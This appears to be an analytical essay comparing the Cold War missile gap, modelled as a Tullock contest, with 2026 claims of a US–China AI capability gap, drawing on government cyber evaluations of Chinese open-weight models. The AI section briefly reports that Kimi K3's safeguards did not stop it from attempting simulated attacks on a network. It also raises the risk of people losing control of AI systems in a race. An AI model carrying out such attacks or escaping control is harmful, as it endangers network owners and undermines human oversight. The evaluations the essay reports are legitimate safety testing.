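| Window of vulnerability | Accurate Soviet missile tests | Too high | Team B's members, Reagan | 50 MX missiles, part of a wider build-up | 1982–83 | Not until 1985, because of the deficit |

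In every case, Americans saw something real but wrongly inferred how many weapons the rival would build, what a system was for or how soon a plan would succeed.

Learning the truth rarely reduced spending. The clearest exceptions were small. Charles Wilson cut a B-52 production goal that the factories had never reached, and Robert McNamara decided not to put Minuteman missiles on trains.

Six of the ten errors were too high and two too low, but these counts do not measure how often governments overestimate their rivals, because people remember false alarms more than correct estimates, which cause no scandal. The Soviet Union also overestimated its rival. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay comparing the missile gap with the wartime atomic bomb project, describes how Soviet leaders in the 1970s believed that the United States was ahead in biological weapons and would cheat on the 1972 treaty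 banning them. They built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had ended the American one.

### A simple contest

A small model helps distinguish what one side loses by misjudging its rival from what it loses by provoking it. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the model in 1980, and it has become the standard benchmark for lobbying, research races and similar rivalries, according to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026).

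Two sides compete for a prize worth V. One side spends x and its rival spends y, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The first side therefore wins with probability x/(x + y), and after paying for its effort it can expect

V·x/(x + y) − x.

One more unit of effort costs 1 and adds Vy/(x + y)² to the expected prize. The best effort is the point at which the two are equal:

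x = √(Vy) − y.

If the rival spends V or more, the best effort is zero. The table shows the results for a prize worth 100.

| Perceived rival effort | Best effort | Chance of winning if the perception is right | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

News of a rival's progress first raises a government's effort and then lowers it, because effort is highest when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose a government is spending 16 against a rival it believes is spending 4, then learns that the rival is really spending 25. Its chance of winning falls from 80 per cent to 39. The contest is now close, so another unit of spending would bring in about 1.5 and cost only 1, and the government should spend more. If it goes up to 25 and then learns that the rival is spending 64, another unit would bring in only about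 0.8, so it would do better to cut back.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose the rival's true effort is 4. A government that knows this spends 16 and has an expected payoff of 64. If it believes the rival's effort is 25, it spends 25 and its expected payoff falls by about 2.8, to about 61.2. If it believes the rival's effort is 1, it spends 9 and its expected payoff falls by about 3.8, to about 60.2.

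The belief of 25 is further off than the belief of 1, since 25 is more than six times the true value and 1 is a quarter of it. An overestimate by a factor of four would lead to a loss of only about 2.3. Against a weak rival, guessing too high therefore leads to a smaller loss than guessing too low, which is roughly what American estimators believed in the 1950s.

The rule fails against a strong rival. If the rival's true effort is 25, a government that estimates it at a quarter of that loses about 0.9, while a government that estimates it at 100 gives up and loses the 25 it could have expected. Spending is also a poor guide to the accuracy of a belief, because a government that mistakes a rival's effort of 4 for 64 still spends 16, exactly the right amount.

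Hedging means choosing an effort that does tolerably well whichever belief is true. If the rival is equally likely to be spending 4 or 25, the best hedge is to spend about 19.4. The payoff is then about 0.5 below the best possible if the rival proves weak, and 0.7 below if it proves strong. Planning only for the stronger rival means spending 25, which puts the payoff 2.8 below the best possible if the rival proves weak. McNamara's "most probable worst case" was closer to planning for the stronger rival than to a hedge.

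All these calculations hold the rival's effort fixed. If the rival answers an effort of 25 with 25 of its own, the payoff falls from about 61 to 25. This drop is about 13 times the loss from the original misjudgement. A precaution that seems to sacrifice little can therefore lead to a large loss if the rival sees it as a threat.

A rival can also react by giving up. By the same formula, the best response of a rival that values the prize at only 25 is 4 against an effort of 16, but nothing against an effort of 25. The government that overestimated this rival would win outright and end up with 75, more than it could have expected from an accurate estimate. Whether overreaction leaves the government worse off thus depends on how much the rival wants the prize, which satellite photographs cannot show.

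The Cold War record fits the costly reaction better, though not perfectly. The Soviet Union approved a Moon landing only after concluding that the Americans were serious about theirs. The United States deployed MIRVs on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. According to *The Origin of MIRV*, the Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978, and its MIRVs then made Americans fear for their own silos. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021) disputes the widespread view of the Cold War as a "mindless" arms race. Albert Wohlstetter's count of low forecasts supports that objection, as does the Soviet Union's decision to keep adding launchers after the United States had stopped. Soviet engineers might also have developed MIRVs without an American example.

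In the model, a hedge is better if it is useful against a strong rival but does little to alarm a weak one. Dispersing bombers and building spare production capacity come closer to this than deploying hundreds of missiles that could destroy silos.

### How observed progress changes effort in races

The simple model has each side choose once, but a race unfolds over time. According to the survey of earlier work in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the first economic models of research races also had firms choose their investment only once. In later models, Christopher Harris, John Vickers and others let firms watch each other's progress and respond. In these models, a firm may invest early to shut out a rival, and a firm that is behind may leapfrog the leader or fall so far back that it becomes discouraged.

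Seeing a rival's effort does not always change a player's own. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that in Tullock's contest, more effort by one player encourages the other to try harder while total effort is below half the value of the prize, and discourages the other above that. Two equal players' efforts add up to exactly half the prize's value, 25 each in the example, so letting one see the other's move first leaves both efforts unchanged.

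*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) describes a more dangerous pattern in races where players can advance steadily or gamble on a risky move. A follower drops out once the leader is far enough ahead, but just before that point it gambles, however poor the odds. The leader may gamble too when the follower is close to quitting. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba looks like a follower's gamble, although he was also developing new ICBMs and had no intention of dropping out.

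Discouragement also depends on whether a lead helps the side that is behind. Sorokin and Matros point out that in Tullock's formula, extra effort by the leader always makes the follower's effort less effective. They built a contest in which the effect can go either way. The leader's research suppresses the follower's when patents or secrecy protect a discovery, but makes it more productive when knowledge leaks through imitation or staff who change jobs. The Soviet atomic bomb, which owed much to espionage, is an example of a follower benefiting from leaked knowledge.

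In this model, an organiser who wants the contestants to work as hard as possible should reveal everything if a lead makes the follower work harder, and nothing if it discourages the follower. Symington and DARPA's leaders, by contrast, assumed that publicising a gap would always bring more effort. The comparison is loose, however, because the model is static and its information concerns each side's costs rather than its progress.

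Secrecy can also prevent restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that would both rather develop at a safer speed g than at full speed, where full speed is 1. Each holds back as long as its rival appears to do the same. A firm that secretly races for a time L before the other notices gains a lasting lead of L(1 − g). If the safer speed is half of full speed and detection takes a year, the firm that cheats gains a lead of half a year. The model implies that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early. Khrushchev instead boasted of missiles he had not built, and so lost any American restraint that his own restraint might have encouraged.

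Laboratory experiments support parts of the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random in a race towards a fixed target and varied how far ahead or behind each player started. Average effort was highest when players were tied, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players also invested more when knowledge had spilled over to them in the previous round.

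An earlier test, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), gave the theory less support. Players raced in a version of Harris and Vickers's model. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and widening the gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. A modest lag therefore need not discourage anyone, even in a game with simple rules. Kassab and Xie's players also knew their relative positions, whereas American officials spent much of the 1950s arguing about where the United States stood relative to the Soviet Union.

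### Where the cases depart from the model

American officials almost never reacted to a large perceived gap by giving up. The Gaither panel, for example, responded to a feared Soviet lead by asking for many more American ICBMs. The contest model fits this pattern if alarming news also raises the value of the prize. The best response to a rival effort of 64 is 16 when the prize is worth 100, but 96 when it is worth 400. Sputnik probably worked this way, since it made Americans care more about space and missiles while also making the Soviet Union look stronger.

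Discouragement did influence which races the United States entered. Wernher von Braun and Hugh Dryden steered Kennedy away from an orbiting laboratory and towards the Moon.

The model also assumes that each side has one budget and one belief. People with different beliefs negotiated American budgets, and some of them justified their requests by citing a gap they did not believe in. Eisenhower approved most of his 1958 supplement to calm other people, and Robert Cooper cited Japan to win votes for computing research he wanted anyway. Giving a more accurate estimate only to the president or DARPA would not have changed either decision much.

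In the model, one side's gain is the other's loss. Deterrence is different because both sides can have forces that would survive an attack, and then neither needs to match the other missile for missile. Once a country's second-strike force is secure, treating missiles as shares of a prize makes a rival's build-up look more threatening than it is.

Prestige fits the winner-takes-all pattern better, but its value depends on an audience. Being first to the Moon was worth a great deal because the world was watching and the Soviet Union had won the earlier contests. Kantor and Whalley's finding of only modest economic effects suggests that the value of winning lay largely in prestige. Since neither government could observe that value directly, officials could justify spending almost any sum by claiming that the prestige was worth it.

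Finally, a government cannot recover money it has already committed when its beliefs change. If it has spent 25 against an imagined rival and then learns that 16 would have been enough, the other 9 is lost. It may sensibly finish a half-built missile that it would never have ordered had it known, but this does not explain new orders. Robinson, in *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, writes that Kennedy went ahead with his build-up after discovering that America was in the lead, and justified it as a hedge against any military imbalance. That account fits his later orders better than those of March 1961, which he placed before the official forecast had fallen.

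### Renshon on biased overestimation

In 2009 the political scientist Jonathan Renshon treated the missile gap as a case of "biased overestimation". Biased errors lean in the same direction, so averaging many people's estimates doesn't remove them as it tends to remove random errors. Forecasts of Soviet ICBMs made before September 1961 look biased in this sense, since even the sceptical Army and Navy gave figures that were too high for 1962 and 1963.

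Renshon also worked with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on biases that favour hawks. One is "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when told that Palestinians had written it (quoted in Econlib, 2015). Analysts may have discounted evidence of Soviet restraint in a similar way. When searches found no launch sites, many suspected concealment, which they would probably have been slower to suspect of an ally.

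The underestimates of the Soviet atomic bomb and the 1960s ICBM force are evidence against any theory that officials always exaggerate. Mirror-imaging, which contributed to the low ICBM forecasts, can also produce overestimates. The Strategy Bridge attributes the bomber gap to it, because analysts assumed the Soviet Union would follow the American lead and build a large intercontinental bomber fleet.

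Overconfidence is a better candidate for a constant bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, describes the view of many political psychologists that such officials are consistently too certain of their judgements. A person can be too certain that a rival is weak as easily as that it is strong. Underestimating rivals can also be deadly. Jervis (1988) cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's observation that wars often begin amid excessive military optimism.

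Some scholars doubt that psychology is needed to explain arms spirals. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, game theorists tend to attribute them to severe but rational uncertainty about what a rival wants and can afford. They are more optimistic than psychologists because, in their models, rivals who compete for a long time learn about each other. The Cold War record gives this only limited support, since American estimates improved mainly where satellites made it possible to count launchers.

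The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* offers a political explanation instead, in which American leaders exaggerate threats to win support for ambitious policies that the country's power makes possible. This fits the campaign against Japan's computers better than Renshon's account does, since Cooper had seen for himself that the Japanese were behind. It fits the CIA's missile analysts less well, because they had no weapon to sell and revised their figures when new evidence arrived.

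Analysts may also lean high deliberately, as insurance, and the contest model shows that this can be reasonable against a weak rival. But the safety margin belongs in the spending decision, where someone can weigh its cost. If analysts add a margin to the estimate and planners then prepare for something worse than the estimate, the country pays for the same margin twice. Hindsight also distorts how we judge the estimates. If Soviet leaders had placed the large missile order that analysts imagined, historians would now be criticizing the Army and Navy for complacency.

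### Glaser on suboptimal arming

Whether a perception was accurate is a separate question from whether the build-up was wise. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether arming is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If its environment requires a build-up, the state should arm, even at the risk of provoking a war. If arming is a poor fit for that environment, it is "suboptimal" and leaves the state less safe. Glaser thinks such races make war unnecessarily likely.

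Overinvestment and suboptimal arming can each occur without the other. A government that hedges sensibly against an uncertain threat has overinvested if the rival turns out to have been weak, but it has not armed suboptimally. If a government knows the truth about the threat and buys extra missiles to satisfy its legislature, that is suboptimal arming but not overinvestment.

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War illustrates the first possibility. American scientists feared a German bomb, but Hitler had decided against a large programme in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* judges that the scientists were still right to press for the American project, which took 0.4 per cent of national output in 1944, given how little they knew. It is more critical of the response to the missile gap. It argues that the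 rush to build ICBMs was not needed to deter a Soviet attack and that it hastened the time when presidents would have only minutes to respond to a warning.

*Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of the missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. That estimate is probably too high for development, since missiles were already a top priority before Sputnik. The fear could more easily have affected how many ICBMs the United States bought.

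Glaser's case studies are the German navy and army before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War. In the Austrian Defence Ministry's review of *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Thomas Pankratz reports Glaser's surprising conclusion that nearly all these states armed suboptimally. Pankratz finds the argument coherent but doubts that such examples can guide policy, because they involve rival great powers of roughly equal standing and don't show how smaller states or international institutions should act.

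Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed*, a study of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979, supports a deeper objection. Green argues that presidents and their advisers chose to compete because they thought it served the country's interests, not because the armed services forced them to. Mahnken explains in *Book Review Roundtable* that these leaders did not believe the two sides had reached a stable stalemate and worried about whether American forces would survive an attack. They also doubted that a democracy could keep up with the Soviet Union in sheer numbers. In Green's view, this is why they sought treaties that limited the size of arsenals but left room for American improvements such as MIRVs.

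Two contributors to the roundtable think Green gives too little weight to interests. Scott Sagan points out that, under military planners' definition of "city", an attack meant to spare Soviet cities would have destroyed them anyway, and that civilian officials did not discover this until the 1980s. This shows that the military could defeat a president's policy on targets, but it is weaker evidence that the military controlled his budget. Jayita Sarkar asks about the role of the companies that built the bombers and missiles and profited from the fear that the nuclear balance was fragile.

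Leaders can also be mistaken when they choose freely. The officials Green describes took seriously the idea that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), concludes from Soviet evidence that Moscow had neither a plan nor the capability to fight and win one.

Glaser's test therefore depends on what officials could reasonably have believed at the time. By that standard, Eisenhower's orders for protected missiles are easy to justify, because the agencies then expected a large Soviet force and American bombers were vulnerable to attack. The last few hundred Minuteman missiles are much harder to justify, because McNamara ordered them after the missile gap had disappeared.

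## What the cases suggest about claims of an AI capability gap

An AI capability gap is a claimed difference between the best AI systems of two countries or companies, usually given in months or in points on a test. In the second half of 2026, estimates of how far China trailed the United States ran from a few weeks to nine months, and others put the gap at 3 or 6 per cent. Almost all the estimates still put the United States ahead. Symington and Kennedy had warned that the country was falling behind the Soviet Union, whereas most people who gave warnings in 2026 feared that the United States was losing its lead.

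### The estimates of 2026

Most of the argument concerns three Chinese models: DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July. All three are open-weight, so anyone can download, alter and run them on suitable computers. The leading American models are closed, and customers can use them only through services the developer controls.

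Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran such models themselves. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 overall with a model from the previous December, and in cyber capabilities (skill at breaking into computer systems) with one from February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. It compares open and closed models rather than countries, but the open models it tested were Chinese and the closed ones American.

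Other figures reached the public through the press. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives a lower one. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued Kimi K3 had cut the lag to weeks. Chris McGuire disagreed in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). By late November the news was less favorable to China, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might widen.

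| Month | Who | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, five subjects | about 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| July | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| July | Bloomberg Intelligence | Model performance in June | 6% |
| July | McGuire | Kimi K3 and Chinese AI generally | 6–8 months |
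| After K3 | Fedasiuk | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | weeks |
| October | China Daily | Top models of each country | about 3% |
| November | Ahmed | Where Chinese models may end up | up to 9 months |

Kimi K3 produced the sharpest disagreement. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten two of the newest American models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On a second test, which uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code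 of their choosing in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

McGuire interprets these results as showing a lag of about six months in hacking. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. If McGuire is right, K3's lag is at the low end of that range. K3 could still have caught up in web design, since skill in hacking is weak evidence of skill in web design.

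### Why the figures disagree

The size of a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, averaged 98 per cent and DeepSeek V4 averaged 96, a gap of 2 points. On two tests whose questions are not public, one of abstract reasoning and one of rewriting software in a new programming language, GPT-5.5 averaged 78.5 per cent and DeepSeek V4 averaged 45, a gap of more than 33 points.

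CAISI deals with part of this problem by borrowing a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. A test full of easy questions will still make almost any two good models look equally capable. If GPT-5.5 solves an easy task 99.9 per cent of the time, V4 should solve it 98.6 per cent of the time, but if GPT-5.5 solves a harder one 90 per cent of the time, V4 should solve it only 39 per cent of the time.

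Even this scale gives no meaningful percentage, because its zero point is arbitrary. V4's score is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's, but it would be only 20 per cent below if CAISI had added 1,000 points to every score, even though the models would be the same. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent. Two months later Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a "record-low" 6 per cent, so the two must have been measuring different things.

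A lag in months is easier to picture, but it doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. AISI judged that two American models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model from February, so it was only four months behind, but the jump had taken place within those four months. AISI warned that its estimate was no basis for predicting whether open models would make the same jump. GLM-5.2 was also further behind on longer tasks, trailing by four months on short hacking problems and almost seven on long attacks.

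The choice of tests can matter more than any of this. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months older. CAISI put the gap at eight months. The two largely agreed on individual scores but disagreed about which tests to count. CAISI even reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science test to check its own set-up. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

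Computing power is only one input to AI models, so a country can be far behind in chips but only slightly behind in models. Bloomberg Intelligence describes American companies as using plentiful Nvidia chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese firms economise. Some Chinese firms may also have saved effort through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chips also determine how many copies of a finished model a company can run. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many copies, that country would have a large advantage. According to McGuire, K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and needs advanced chips, almost all of which come from American firms.

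A lead of a few months may hardly matter for military purposes. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls it effectively meaningless to armed forces because they work on a timescale of years. For a criminal planning an attack, a weaker model that complies could be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, but the public versions keep them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

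### The warning from the missile gap

In 2022, before any of these models existed, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned policymakers about "mistaken sprints", in which a country races towards a technology against a rival that is not racing. Its two examples were the missile gap and the wartime atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard pressed for the bomb because they feared a German one. Hitler passed up a large programme because German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

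The article argues that, besides costing money, the American atomic bomb project brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal. It also reports that Einstein and Szilard, and later the missile-gap analyst Daniel Ellsberg, came to call their part in these efforts the greatest mistake of their lives.

The German case is a stronger warning against continuing a weapons project than against starting one. Even the article defends the decision to start. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The American project continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. McNamara's missile orders after September 1961 followed the same pattern.

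Judgments of AI progress may be especially prone to such mistakes. The Bulletin's 2022 article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings's argument that a country can fake progress in software fairly easily and so lead others to chase abilities that nobody can achieve. The article dismisses talk of an "AI gap" because the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. More than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States, for example, intended to stay. The point about chips still holds to a large extent, but the article appeared before Chinese models had narrowed the gap to a few months.

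Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, also challenged the "AI arms race" narrative in an interview, CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025), where he discussed how much the Defense Department's culture would have to change before it could use AI well. He told senators in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023) that he was the only senior officer to have set up and led two Pentagon organisations for putting AI into use. His experience supports the view that armed forces struggle more with adopting a technology than with obtaining it.

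Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and each believe it is ahead or about to lose. A race could end with a rival in front or with a war, and they add a danger the Cold War did not have, that people might lose control of the systems they were racing to build. They note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. They think China does not yet seem bent on such a race. Kyle Chan similarly told a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing wants AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services and is not aiming at AGI. An American sprint could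 change that, much as Apollo helped persuade Moscow to approve a Moon landing.

Many scholars doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the analogy and sets out the usual objections that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is hard to detect. Scholars also tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, since AI is not a weapon system. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The missile gap is probably best used this way, as a checklist of errors to look for in claims of an AI gap, even if the technology is different.

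### The old errors and Kimi K3

The claim that K3 erased the American lead is a good one to check, because so much evidence followed within days.

Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could launch a heavy rocket, and many people took it as proof of a missile force. K3's early scores were a similar demonstration. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. One success proves that K3 can complete the attack, but an attacker or an employer would also want to know how often it succeeds. The test also didn't show how K3 would perform against defenders, because the simulated network had none. Treating a demonstration as a measure of overall strength can also lead people to underestimate that strength. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Chinese businesses and government services already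 use Chinese open models widely, which tests of ability don't measure.

In 1958 Symington compared the most missiles the Soviet Union might build with the number the United States planned to build. Commentators on K3 risked a similar mismatch when they compared China's newest model with American ones already on sale, though Axios did mention that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer systems coming. Forecasts from a short trend have the same weakness as the production curve the Air Force drew from ten Bisons. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. At that rate it would have closed by the end of August, but China Daily still reported a gap of about 3 per cent in October. Ahmed's "up to nine months" is a maximum that readers can easily mistake for a prediction, as they did with the 500 missiles of 1957.

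The Air Force and Convair stood to gain from a high count of Soviet missiles. The interests around AI are more complicated. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that chief executives were arguing they could not slow down because China would catch up. Anthropic, which accuses Moonshot of distilling its models, would benefit from action against Chinese developers. Nvidia, which sells chips to run all kinds of models, was among 25 companies that signed a letter against early restrictions on open models. Others gain from reassurance that America is ahead. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the K3 test to declare American dominance in AI. An estimate that suits those who make it may still be correct, as with the Army and Navy in 1961. AISI's tests give some support to CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2, since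 they also found the model's hacking skills on short tasks similar to those of an American model from February. The two bodies work together closely, so this is not a fully independent check.

Khrushchev exaggerated because nobody could inspect his factories. Chinese developers also have much to gain from impressive claims. By July 2026, Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months. The company placed its GLM-5.2 model between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 performed significantly worse than a Claude version older than both. Still, the companies have been more candid than Khrushchev was. According to The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek acknowledged when it released V4 that it trailed the best American systems by roughly three to six months, and the research group Epoch AI put the lag nearer seven.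 Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A Chinese company might even prefer to look weaker than it is, since strong results invite tighter controls on chips.

Secrecy also affects the evidence, though less than it did when Eisenhower could not mention the U-2. CAISI keeps some tests private because developers could otherwise train their models on the questions. This gives CAISI more reason to trust the scores but makes them harder for others to check. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, part of China's apparent progress depends on American hardware, but the public cannot easily confirm the claim.

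### What could play CORONA's part

CORONA settled the missile gap question because it could photograph every region where missiles might be, so finding none was finally evidence that none were there. No single source gives such complete coverage of AI, but two partial sources together could narrow the range of plausible estimates.

Direct testing is the better developed of the two. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own machines, which no American could have done with an SS-6. Such tests give a minimum for what a rival can do, provided the developer has not trained on the questions. AISI, for example, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its methods to each one. A test also measures only the skills it includes, and the overall cyber score for K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

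The greater limit is that testing released models cannot rule out a stronger one that its developer has kept private. CAISI's eight-month gap was between the best models each country had released. If a Chinese company held back a stronger one, the real gap would be smaller, and if an American company did, it would be larger.

Counts of chips and data centres could give a rough upper limit on how much training a country can do, because large training runs need a lot of hardware and electricity. Customs and sales records can help to track chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings. But smugglers have brought restricted chips into China, according to Axios, and a company can rent machines abroad, as Moonshot allegedly did. Photographs of a data centre also do not show what its owner is training, just as photographs of the Soviet launch range in 1963 did not show whether its new rocket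 was for the Moon. A forecast of models based on a chip count is a capability estimate, and it carries the same risk that readers will mistake it for a plan.

Analysts of Chinese AI nevertheless have more evidence than American analysts had about Soviet missiles in 1960. The Americans had no Soviet missile to test and no reliable upper limit on how many existed. A Chinese developer has at least the abilities of its released model, and analysts can try to estimate how much more its hardware would allow.

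### The case against the comparison

The strongest reason to take claims about Chinese AI seriously is that much of the progress is real, unlike the hundreds of Soviet missiles behind the missile gap claims, which nobody could find. DW describes China's lag as having shrunk from up to five years to a few months. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025, and four to seven months for those released in 2026. K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and got six steps further through the simulated attack. The progress also doesn't depend on one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

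Underestimating China would also be dangerous. AISI treats the lag as time for network defenders to prepare, because the abilities of today's best closed models may soon be available without the same safeguards. A defender who relied on the upper end of Amodei's range would plan for a year. If the true lag is four months, attackers will have the tools eight months before the defence is ready. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. A government that worried only about repeating the missile gap might underestimate its rival, as analysts did before the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

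The comparison is weakest on money. The government was the only customer for Minuteman missiles, whereas companies build data centres largely because they hope to sell the AI services they run. Caixin's summary of the AI Index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, close to the cost of Apollo in today's money. American developers would be competing with one another even if China had no AI industry. Any overinvestment caused by misjudging China could therefore be small.

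News of Chinese progress can even discourage spending. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which many people called a "Sputnik moment", American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Gul's article in Fortune. Congress had responded to Sputnik by voting more money, but R1 led investors to question whether AI companies needed so much, because DeepSeek seemed to have done well with less. K3 raised the same doubt. Axios wrote that it put pressure on American developers' prices and on the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

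Price may matter more than ability. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American focus on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* likens this to the way Chinese firms took market share in cars and consumer electronics. If the comparison holds, the United States could lose customers even while its models remain more capable. However, McGuire points out that Moonshot charges more for K3 than some versions of the leading American models cost.

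### Gap claims in the argument over safety rules

Claims about China's position have entered the debate over regulation. Five weeks before K3 appeared, Anthropic proposed letting the government block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. The day after the release, Axios reported that K3 had strengthened the case of David Sacks, a technology investor who favours "permissionless innovation" with targeted safeguards. It also reported that many in Washington saw a choice between tougher rules, which could slow American developers just as China sped up, and looser ones, which could let them release dangerous systems. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

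Showing that a claim of an AI gap changed a decision would require the same kinds of evidence as for the missile gap. Sacks had argued for light regulation for years, so K3 cannot explain his position, although it may have persuaded others. A clearer case would be a developer that shortened its safety testing because of a Chinese release. The prospect of a Soviet flight around the Moon probably had a similar effect on NASA, making it more willing to accept the risks of Apollo 8.

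The same claim can also support opposite policies. After K3, some people wanted fewer rules for American developers, and the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. McGuire wanted tighter control of chips. Others argue that a lead should provide time for safety work. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that it would provide much, because Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos and rival AI teams would probably stay just as close behind. Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. If that model is right, an accurate report that China has nearly caught up would be a reason for more care, although people who publicise such reports often use them to argue for speed.
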